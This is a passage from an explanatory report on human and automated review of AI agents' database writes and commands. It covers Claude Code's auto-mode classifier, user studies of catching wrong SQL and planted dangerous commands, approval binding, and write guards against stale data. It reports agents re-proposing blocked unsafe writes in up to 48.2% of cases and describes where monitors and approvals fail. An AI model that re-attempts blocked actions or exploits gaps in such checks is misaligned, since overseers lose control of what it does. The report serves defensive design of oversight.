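- a vague administrative task, such as "clean up old logs"

For a high-risk request, the agent has to show the user a plan with warnings and wait for an explicit yes. For DROP and TRUNCATE, it has to ask twice.

These are sensible categories, but the model that may have misunderstood the request also decides whether the user sees the plan. The model doesn't need to make that decision for writes. AskDB already has one tool for SELECT statements and another for statements that change something, so ordinary code could require confirmation for every call to the second tool. AskDB's benchmark tests don't show how often the agent puts requests in the wrong category. The simulated user in those tests approved whatever the agent asked to confirm.

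Claude Code's auto mode uses fixed rules for the easy cases and sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, to a classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review, and so do actions that the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as one for any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous actions bypass the classifier. Edits to project files also run without review, since the user can inspect and reverse them later with version control.

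A task that one agent delegates to another needs an extra check, because the second agent treats the first agent's instruction as a request from its user. The classifier examines the task when the first agent delegates it, while the task can still be compared with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, or stops if no user is present. The agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one more attempt, but Claude Code doesn't ask the user before running a harmful action that the classifier has allowed.

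## How well people catch a wrong query or a dangerous action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier. How much users lose by this depends on how carefully they were reading actions before approving them. Experiments with database queries and agents' commands give some idea of how often people catch a wrong or dangerous one.

### Tools for checking a query

Take the earlier question "Who outside Sales earns at least 30?" and the SQL that answered it with `salary > 30`. Someone who knows SQL can find the wrong operator and correct it. For people who don't, researchers have built tools that explain the query and often let the user fix it without writing SQL. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, and Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, describe several:

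| tool | what the user sees | how the user corrects the query |
|---|---|---|
| QueryVis | a diagram of the query's logic | the tool only explains |
| SQLVis | a diagram of the tables, columns and keys involved | by editing the SQL |
| MISP | multiple-choice questions about parts the model was unsure of | by choosing an answer |
| DIY | steps in English, with results from a small sample of the data | by picking another table, column or value from a menu |
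| STEPS | steps in English | by editing the steps |
| SQLucid | steps in English, with results from the whole database and highlighted columns | by rewriting, adding or deleting a step |

For the salary query, SQLucid would show steps much like these:

```
1. In table employees.
2. Keep the records where department is not Sales
   and salary is greater than 30.
3. Return the name.
```

Clicking step 1 shows all five employees, and clicking step 2 shows only White. A user may notice that Adams, who earns exactly 30, is missing. The user can change "greater than 30" to "at least 30", and a model rewrites that part of the SQL. Pointing at a word such as "salary" highlights the column it refers to. SQLucid takes its explanations from STEPS, which, like REMIT, translates each clause by fixed rules.

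*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reports that QueryVis diagrams help people understand a complicated query faster than they would from the SQL alone. The reader still has to notice if the query answers the wrong question.

### Repairing queries that start out wrong

Ning and colleagues gave 26 people from a university campus 45 minutes to fix as many wrong SQL queries as they could. Nine were new to SQL, ten had some experience and seven knew it well. The queries were mistakes that three text-to-SQL models had made on Spider questions. For each query, participants were randomly given DIY, SQLVis, MISP or no aid, in which case they edited the SQL directly.

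| aid | queries fixed | average time for a correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| none (direct editing) | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up 82% of the time if the aids had no effect). On easy queries, the aids slowed people down, from an average of 32 seconds with direct editing to between 56 and 96 seconds. Most attempts to fix hard queries failed regardless of method, and participants fixed only 30% of them overall.

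Half of the participants still ranked DIY the most useful of the four options, and most thought it helped them find the error. Fixing the error was harder, because DIY's menus could replace a column but not add a missing clause. When one participant asked MISP to change a column in the SELECT clause, it also changed a column in the join. MISP didn't explain its new queries, so users had to check them from scratch.

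The comparison may be somewhat biased against the aids. If a participant ignored the aid and edited the SQL, the researchers counted the task as direct editing. Experts ignored DIY on about half of the tasks where they had it, and novices on only 14%, so experts are overrepresented in the direct-editing results. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people notice a wrong query, since the participants' job was to repair errors.

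### Why SQLucid did better

Three of the same researchers later developed SQLucid, partly in response to these results. Tian and colleagues tested it on 30 university students, 15 of whom had never used SQL. Each student used SQLucid, DIY and MISP for ten minutes each, with eight Spider questions to answer per tool. All three tools used the same model, which wrote a correct query on the first attempt about half the time.

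| tool | tasks completed, out of 8 | share of completed tasks that were correct | correct answers, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 1.6 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 3.5 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 5.6 |

The percentages leave out tasks that participants skipped or ran out of time for. Participants who completed a task with a wrong query thought the query was right. This happened in 44% of the completed tasks with MISP and 15% with SQLucid. Students who had never used SQL did nearly as well with SQLucid as the experts, with 5.4 correct answers against 5.9.

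These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. SQLucid beat two tools that had failed to beat direct editing, but Tian and colleagues had no group that edited the SQL directly. Direct editing would hardly have been an option for the 15 students who knew no SQL. The study's 85% also includes questions that the model got right on the first try, whereas everyone in the earlier experiment started from a wrong query.

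SQLucid probably makes repairs easier, because a user can describe a missing step in English. In a test with eight people, a version without the highlighting and intermediate results reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the full version. The number of completed tasks fell more clearly, from 6.4 to 4.9. The test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the editable steps account for most of the accuracy and that the other features mainly save time.

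The explanation can also look right when the query is wrong. In a separate test, one of SQLucid's designers used it on 100 questions and got 89 right. For a question about French citizens, the finished query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". A step that keeps the records where citizenship is French seems to match the question exactly, so somebody would have to look at the data to see the problem.

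### Checking generated SQL or writing it by hand

Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 people who knew at least basic SQL the same 12 questions from BIRD. Ten used a text-to-SQL system and could read and edit its query before running it. For comparison, the other ten wrote their own SQL without a model, in an editor from the data company Snowflake.

People with generated SQL spent 31% less time per question than people who wrote the SQL themselves, but they got 46% of the questions right, compared with 64%. The accuracy gap has a p-value of 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 39 percentage points with generated SQL to a gain of 2. Excluding one participant whose system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, the scores are 50% and 64%. The groups had similar numbers of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with generated SQL and 4.2 without.

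The first version of the paper reported the opposite result, with accuracy rising from 50% to 75% when people used generated SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng later could not trace those figures to graded queries. They reran every submitted query, corrected one faulty reference answer, and published the new figures with the data.

More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. For example, one question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with generated SQL submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

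The eleven participants with usable think-aloud recordings did check, looking at the structure of the database on nearly every task. But their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they had the right answer. With generated SQL, they got 57% of the tasks right when they had said something positive while working and 38% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample. With handwritten SQL, the figures were nearly the same (65% and 67%).

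Ipeirotis and Zheng acknowledge limits to these findings. With ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. The three databases were small and had clear column names, and each question came with a hint about which columns to use, which removed much of the ambiguity that real users face. The results also can't show how people who don't know SQL would perform. Everyone received a flat $100, so participants lost no money for a wrong answer, and it is easier to accept a finished query than to abandon a half-written one.

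The most serious gap is that the researchers did not record the SQL the system first produced, so they can't tell how many of the system's errors people caught or how many correct queries people broke by editing them. They propose testing this directly in future work by planting wrong queries and counting how many users notice.

### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with commands from a coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers took part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands:

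| | classifier blocked | classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

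The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were more blatant than many real mistakes. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

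Its figures from ordinary use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It is more telling that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode with no permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

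Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

Files show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, and counts 105 in which the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it has approved all the code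 in that script. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. This is consistent with the experiment, which tested people during a long run of routine prompts. An engineer who knows that the next command will alter a production database may well read it more closely, but the experiment didn't measure that.

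### The dispute over reviewing every query

Jerry Nixon of Microsoft calls the review of every query "unrealistic and impractical". He objects that users have limited knowledge and that constant review defeats the purpose of an agent, which should leave people with less to think about. Review could even make things worse, because once somebody has approved a wrong query, the business may rely on its results instead of looking for the error.

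Nixon was promoting a Microsoft product that avoids model-written SQL, but the experiments largely support the diagnosis. Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants knew SQL, had hints and weren't under much time pressure, yet they still submitted many wrong queries. A company should expect worse results if it asks people who can't read SQL to do the same job dozens of times a day.

One answer to Nixon is to ask people less often, about larger decisions, and explain those decisions better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. How closely the practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. They also wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked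 for and whether they could undo it, which is often unclear from the command alone.

Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but Anthropic's test suggests that it would not be enough. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts from 100 to ten, without changing the prompts themselves, might only bring approvals back down to that rate.

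The evidence that better explanations help is stronger, at least for queries that only read data. SQLucid's users accepted fewer wrong queries than users of the other two tools. Still, 15% of the queries they accepted were wrong, although their average confidence was 6.4 out of 7.

The argument for larger decisions rests mainly on another figure from Anthropic. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve plans automatically. But a plan differs from a command in more than its format. It usually comes before the work starts, when the user still has the request in mind and changes are easy to make. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach. Nobody knows how many of the rejected or approved plans were wrong.

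### Do people find the flaws in a plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on plan review. The researchers recruited 347 people online to work with an assistant on six everyday tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit-card payment and a trip to Japan. They analysed data from 248 participants and excluded most of the others for failing attention checks. The assistant used GPT-3.5 and acted in a simulation. It wrote a plan in English and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

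The study had four groups of participants. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as the assistant proposed it, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. All participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome.

Most people trusted the flawed plans. In the groups that could not edit them, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan, nearly the same as the 81% to 97% who trusted each correct one.

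People who trusted the flawed plan for the credit-card task were usually right about the outcome, because the assistant completed that task correctly 78% of the time without any help. The currency task is better evidence that people miss flawed plans. Its plan never worked without editing, but at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it.

The flaw in the currency plan was also hard to see. Someone who read the plan as ordinary English would find both transactions the user wanted, buying euros and selling dollars. But the plan put them in the same step, and the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. The participants had been through a tutorial that explained the one-action limit.

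Being able to edit the plans did not make people better at judging them. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also damaged plans that had been correct. In one task, the assistant had to set an alarm for every weekday and then change Thursday's. It succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan, but only 75% to 82% of the time when participants could edit the plan. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans.

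The experiment by He and colleagues shows that giving people a readable plan and asking them to judge it is not enough to make them find the flaws, even when they have only six plans to check and earn a small bonus for each good one. It does not refute the case for asking people about larger decisions, because the model was weak by current standards and participants could not simply reject a plan, as users of Claude Code can.

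Checking the actions one at a time made a clear difference in only one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants could notice this by comparing the itinerary on the screen with the task description, without knowing how the assistant worked. When they could step in at that point, the success rate rose from about 5% to about 22%, so most still ended up with the wrong trip.

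## From approval to execution

A careful review helps only if the system then runs what the reviewer approved, and if the data it runs on still justifies the approval. Either condition can fail even when the reviewer made no mistake.

### Running the approved text

Suppose a user approves the UPDATE that moves Brown to Marketing. A badly designed client program might tell the model that the user has agreed and let it write the statement again. The model could then produce the other UPDATE, which the user hasn't approved and which would give Sales a new manager.

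To prevent this, ordinary software can store the exact call before asking the user to approve it, then run the stored copy without involving the model again. If the text or arguments change in between, the approval lapses. European payment rules already work this way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a customer enters to approve an online payment is tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Software for running agents is often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight systems, and in four of them the action that ran could differ from the approved one.

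Microsoft closed a gap of this kind in its Agent Framework in June 2026. According to moonbox3's *Python* (2026), a developer's description of the change, the framework now stores each pending call with its function name and arguments in a standard format, so differences in layout don't matter. If an approval comes back with different arguments, the framework ignores it and keeps waiting. Reviewers therefore can't edit a call while approving it, although they can in LangChain's tutorial.

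peibekwe's *Python* (2026) describes a related fix for workflows that developers define in advance. When such a workflow resumes, it takes the call from the stored request that the user approved. An automated review of a draft pointed out that the workflow still looked up where to send the result after the approval, so an approved call could have delivered its output to a different conversation. Microsoft was still tightening the connection between approvals and stored calls in November, as Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows.

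A reviewer can also approve the wrong call by clicking too late. Suppose two people have the same pending call on their screens. One approves it, and the agent runs it and stops at a new call. The other then clicks "Approve" on the old screen, which could approve the new call by mistake. *ADR-132* (2026), a design document for an extension to the content management system TYPO3, deals with this by attaching a digest to each decision. The digest is a short code computed from the pending calls, and any change to them produces a different code. Just before running the pending calls, the software computes their digest again and compares the two. If they differ or the decision has no digest, nothing runs and the agent goes back to waiting for review. The software also refuses to run a write if it can't record the approval.

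Storing the call lets the user approve or reject it hours later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an application can save a paused agent's state and resume the same run after a decision. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call and lets the agent do other work while the call awaits approval. But in the meantime, the agent or someone else may change the data that made the call reasonable.

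Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other infrastructure, can save a plan of its changes for people to review. When somebody applies the saved plan, Terraform makes only those changes (HashiCorp, *Create a Terraform plan*). Terraform also numbers each new version of its record of the infrastructure and saves the current number in the plan. If the number has changed by the time somebody applies the plan, Terraform rejects the plan with the message "Saved plan is stale", according to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The number covers only Terraform's own record, so it does not change when somebody reconfigures a server by hand.

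### When the data changes after the check

Programmers call this kind of race "time of check to time of use". A program checks that an action is allowed, something changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) argues that agents are prone to it because they reason between tool calls and have no standard way to combine a check and an action into one indivisible step. Waiting for a person to approve the action lengthens the time between the check and the action.

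*Mind the Gap* also introduces a test with 66 tasks. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tools reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Databases have had stronger remedies for decades, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares them on agents' writes.

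One of their examples is an agent that wants to promote a snapshot, which here means making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, that policy allows its promotion and that nobody has promoted it yet. Its row has version number 17, and the number goes up whenever somebody changes the row. Without protection, the agent's statement would be:

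```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = TRUE
WHERE id = 12;
```

A guard is an extra condition at the end of this statement. Zheng and colleagues tested three, which look like this in simplified form:

```
-- global guard: nothing in the system has changed
AND (SELECT last_value FROM change_counter) = 840

-- version guard: this row has not changed
AND version = 17

-- condition guard: the promotion is still justified
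AND validation = 'PASSED' AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
AND integrity = 'OK' AND promoted = FALSE
```

The guards respond differently to changes that happen after the agent has read the row:

| change | version afterwards | global guard | version guard | condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the snapshot fails validation | 18 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| an audit updates a field in the row | 18 | blocks | blocks | allows |
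| a program writes a monitoring note elsewhere | 17 | blocks | allows | allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The version guard can't distinguish it from the audit, because both change the version from 17 to 18. The condition guard distinguishes them by checking the facts that justify the promotion.

The guard, meaning the condition the row must still meet, has to be in the WHERE clause of the UPDATE. If the program checks the condition with a SELECT and then sends an UPDATE without it, the row can change between the two statements and the UPDATE will still run. When the guard blocks a write, the database changes zero rows without raising an error, so the program has to check how many rows changed.

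A program can also keep the check separate and protect the gap with a transaction:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT validation, policy, integrity, promoted
FROM snapshots WHERE id = 12 FOR UPDATE;
-- the program checks the four values
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = TRUE WHERE id = 12;
COMMIT;
```

FOR UPDATE locks the row, so others must wait for the COMMIT before they can change it. In a serializable transaction, the program leaves out FOR UPDATE, and others can change the row. But the database cancels a transaction if the combined result could not have come from running the transactions one after another, and the program then starts again and reads the new data. Either kind of transaction should begin only after the user has approved the action.

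### How the guards performed

Zheng and colleagues wrote sixteen operations for PostgreSQL, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting somebody a role. They tried each one under eleven conditions: one with no interference, five in which a change made the action unsafe, and five similar ones in which the change was harmless. A second program made the change at the worst possible moment for the method under test. With twenty trials per combination, each method faced 3,520 decisions:

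| method | unsafe writes, out of all decisions | actions blocked after harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| separate check, then an unprotected UPDATE | 45.5% | 0% |
| global guard | 0% | 100% |
| version guard | 0% | 80% |
| condition guard | 0% | 0% |
| row lock | 0% | 0% |
| serializable transaction | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% is the share of trials with a harmful change (five of eleven conditions), so the separate check caught none of those changes.

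That result depends on the forced timing. In another experiment, up to sixteen programs changed the data at random moments while agents paused before each action. Unprotected writes were unsafe in up to two thirds of attempts in the busiest setting that Zheng and colleagues highlight, but a separate check immediately before the write reduced unsafe writes to 0.2% or less in every setting. A late check is much better than none against accidents, but it is a poor defense against an attacker who can time the change, and moving the same condition into the UPDATE takes almost no extra work.

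Unnecessary blocks can also prevent an agent from completing most of its work. With sixteen programs writing and 70% of their changes harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global guard. The choice of guard would rarely matter for an agent that promotes a few snapshots a day, and a version guard is easier to write.

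The row lock prevents unsafe writes partly by delaying the harmful change. If the agent locks the snapshot first, the promotion goes through, and the failed validation is recorded a moment later. The promotion was justified when it happened, but other programs are now using a snapshot that has failed validation. Something else has to detect this and withdraw the snapshot.

### Version numbers from the model

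A version guard needs the version number that the agent saw. Having the software record this number when it serves the data proved safer than having the model include it in the tool call. Zheng and colleagues tested both designs on 3,456 proposed actions from three small open-weight models. The guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the number supplied by the model, and in none when it used the recorded number.

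The models sometimes wrote a different version number from the one they had read. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its call. The snapshot then fails validation, which raises its version to 18. The guard compares 18 with 18 and allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The other two models copied the number more accurately and had unsafe-write rates of at most 1.1%. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but the software already has the right number, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

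### Dangers that nobody listed

The condition guard's perfect score covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues also prepared five dangers that their conditions did not mention, and the guard let all of them through in every trial:

| action | what changed after the agent read the data | version guard |
|---|---|---|
| promote a snapshot | somebody promoted a newer one | blocks |
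| grant a role | the approval for it expired | blocks |
| replace a compromised credential | another replacement began | blocks |
| delete an unused file | a job began to use it | allows |
| give a job more workers | the shared quota ran out | allows |

The version guard blocked three of these actions because the change affected the row the agent was about to write. It blocks any write to a row that has changed, whether or not anyone foresaw the change, so it also blocks some writes unnecessarily. For a rare and serious action, such as granting administrator rights, a few unnecessary blocks may be acceptable. A program could also use both guards.

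Neither guard prevented the deletion, because the reference to the file was in another table. Adding a condition that no such reference exists prevented the deletion when the reference was already committed. When the other program had inserted its reference but not yet committed it, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials and left a job that depended on a deleted file. The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's row before doing anything else. The fix works only if every program that adds references follows the same rule, which is one more reason to put such rules in the database.

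Permissions held by another system have a similar weakness. When the software checked permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database, no revocation made between the two steps stopped the write.

A blocked agent may try the same action again. In another test, Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions and varied the message sent to the model. When the message included only a notice that the version had changed and possibly outdated data, models proposed the unsafe write again after 48.2% of the blocks. Providing current data reduced this to 26.6%. Adding an explanation that a precondition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the precondition reduced it to 1.6%. The guard would also stop the repeated attempts, but a good explanation saves work by making them less frequent.

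### Comparing the result with the approval

A system can also compare what a write did with what the user approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which makes this comparison before committing the transaction. In the paper's example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The approval can be used only once and applies only to the current data, so it lapses if somebody blocks the vendor in the meantime.

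EffectMatch then runs the UPDATE in an open transaction and lists every change. If a trigger has also inserted a notification, the list contains two changes but the approval covers only one, so EffectMatch rolls both back and stops any later steps that depend on the payment.

In tests with twelve business tasks, EffectMatch rejected all the faulty results and accepted all the clean ones. It needs a precise list of permitted changes from a source other than the agent's own call. It must also observe or block every route by which the write could have a lasting effect, and it does not start if it finds a route it can't classify.

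### Emails, payments and lost replies

A database transaction cannot hold back a payment to an outside company. Suppose the shop's agent asks a bank to pay $500 and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the bank made the payment. If it retries, the vendor may get $1,000, and if it gives up, the vendor may get nothing.

An idempotency key solves this if the bank supports it. The software attaches this unique code to the request and reuses it for every retry. The bank stores the code, and if the same code arrives again, the bank returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. The software should create the key when the user approves the payment. If the model generates a new key for each attempt, the bank will treat the retries as separate payments.

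The choice of key determines what counts as the same action. If the shop builds the keys for its $10 credits from order numbers, a retry can't credit the same order twice, but Lee still gets $20 for two late orders. A key built from the customer number and the name of the task would limit Lee to one credit. Neither key would prevent a duplicate if a colleague had already credited Lee by hand, without a key. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem when they relied on a marker to detect completed actions, because it missed those that somebody else had carried out without the marker.

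If a service has no such keys, the software can check whether the first request went through before trying again. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before it sends the request, so a crash can't lead to a second payment under the same approval. If it can't find out whether the payment went through, it records the result as unknown and stops. This prevents an automatic duplicate, but someone may have to check with the bank.

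### What undo can replace

Some designs let the agent act before anyone checks its work. *GoEX* (2024) called its version "post-facto LLM validation", in which the user reviews what the agent did and reverses it if necessary. For actions that can't be reversed, GoEX offered ways to limit the possible damage. Its developers hoped that agents would eventually need little human checking.

This has an advantage over a preview because the user judges the actual result. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that combines the two. It runs a command, gives a second model a report of the effects and keeps the result if that model approves. The command doesn't run again, so the outcome can't differ from the one the model reviewed. But the report covers only the effects that the system observed, and the reviewing model's instructions tell it not to treat the absence of a recorded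 network connection as proof of safety.

Outside such a controlled environment, undoing an action usually means compensating for it, such as by refunding a payment or sending a correction to an email. Actions that can't be fully reversed this way have to be checked before they run. A refund can restore the balance, but the vendor may already have shipped the goods. A correction doesn't make the recipient forget the first email, and a salary list can't be retrieved once a stranger has received it.

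Undoing a database change can cause damage of its own if other people have kept working. Suppose an agent made Baker the manager of Sales by mistake, and a colleague has since appointed Fisher. Restoring Jones would erase the colleague's decision, so the reversal needs a guard as well:

```
UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Jones'
WHERE department = 'Sales' AND manager = 'Baker';
```

This statement restores Jones only if Baker is still the manager. Somebody also has to notice the mistake while it can still be reversed. The user in Davidson and Kaplan's dialogue noticed in time only because a later answer looked wrong.
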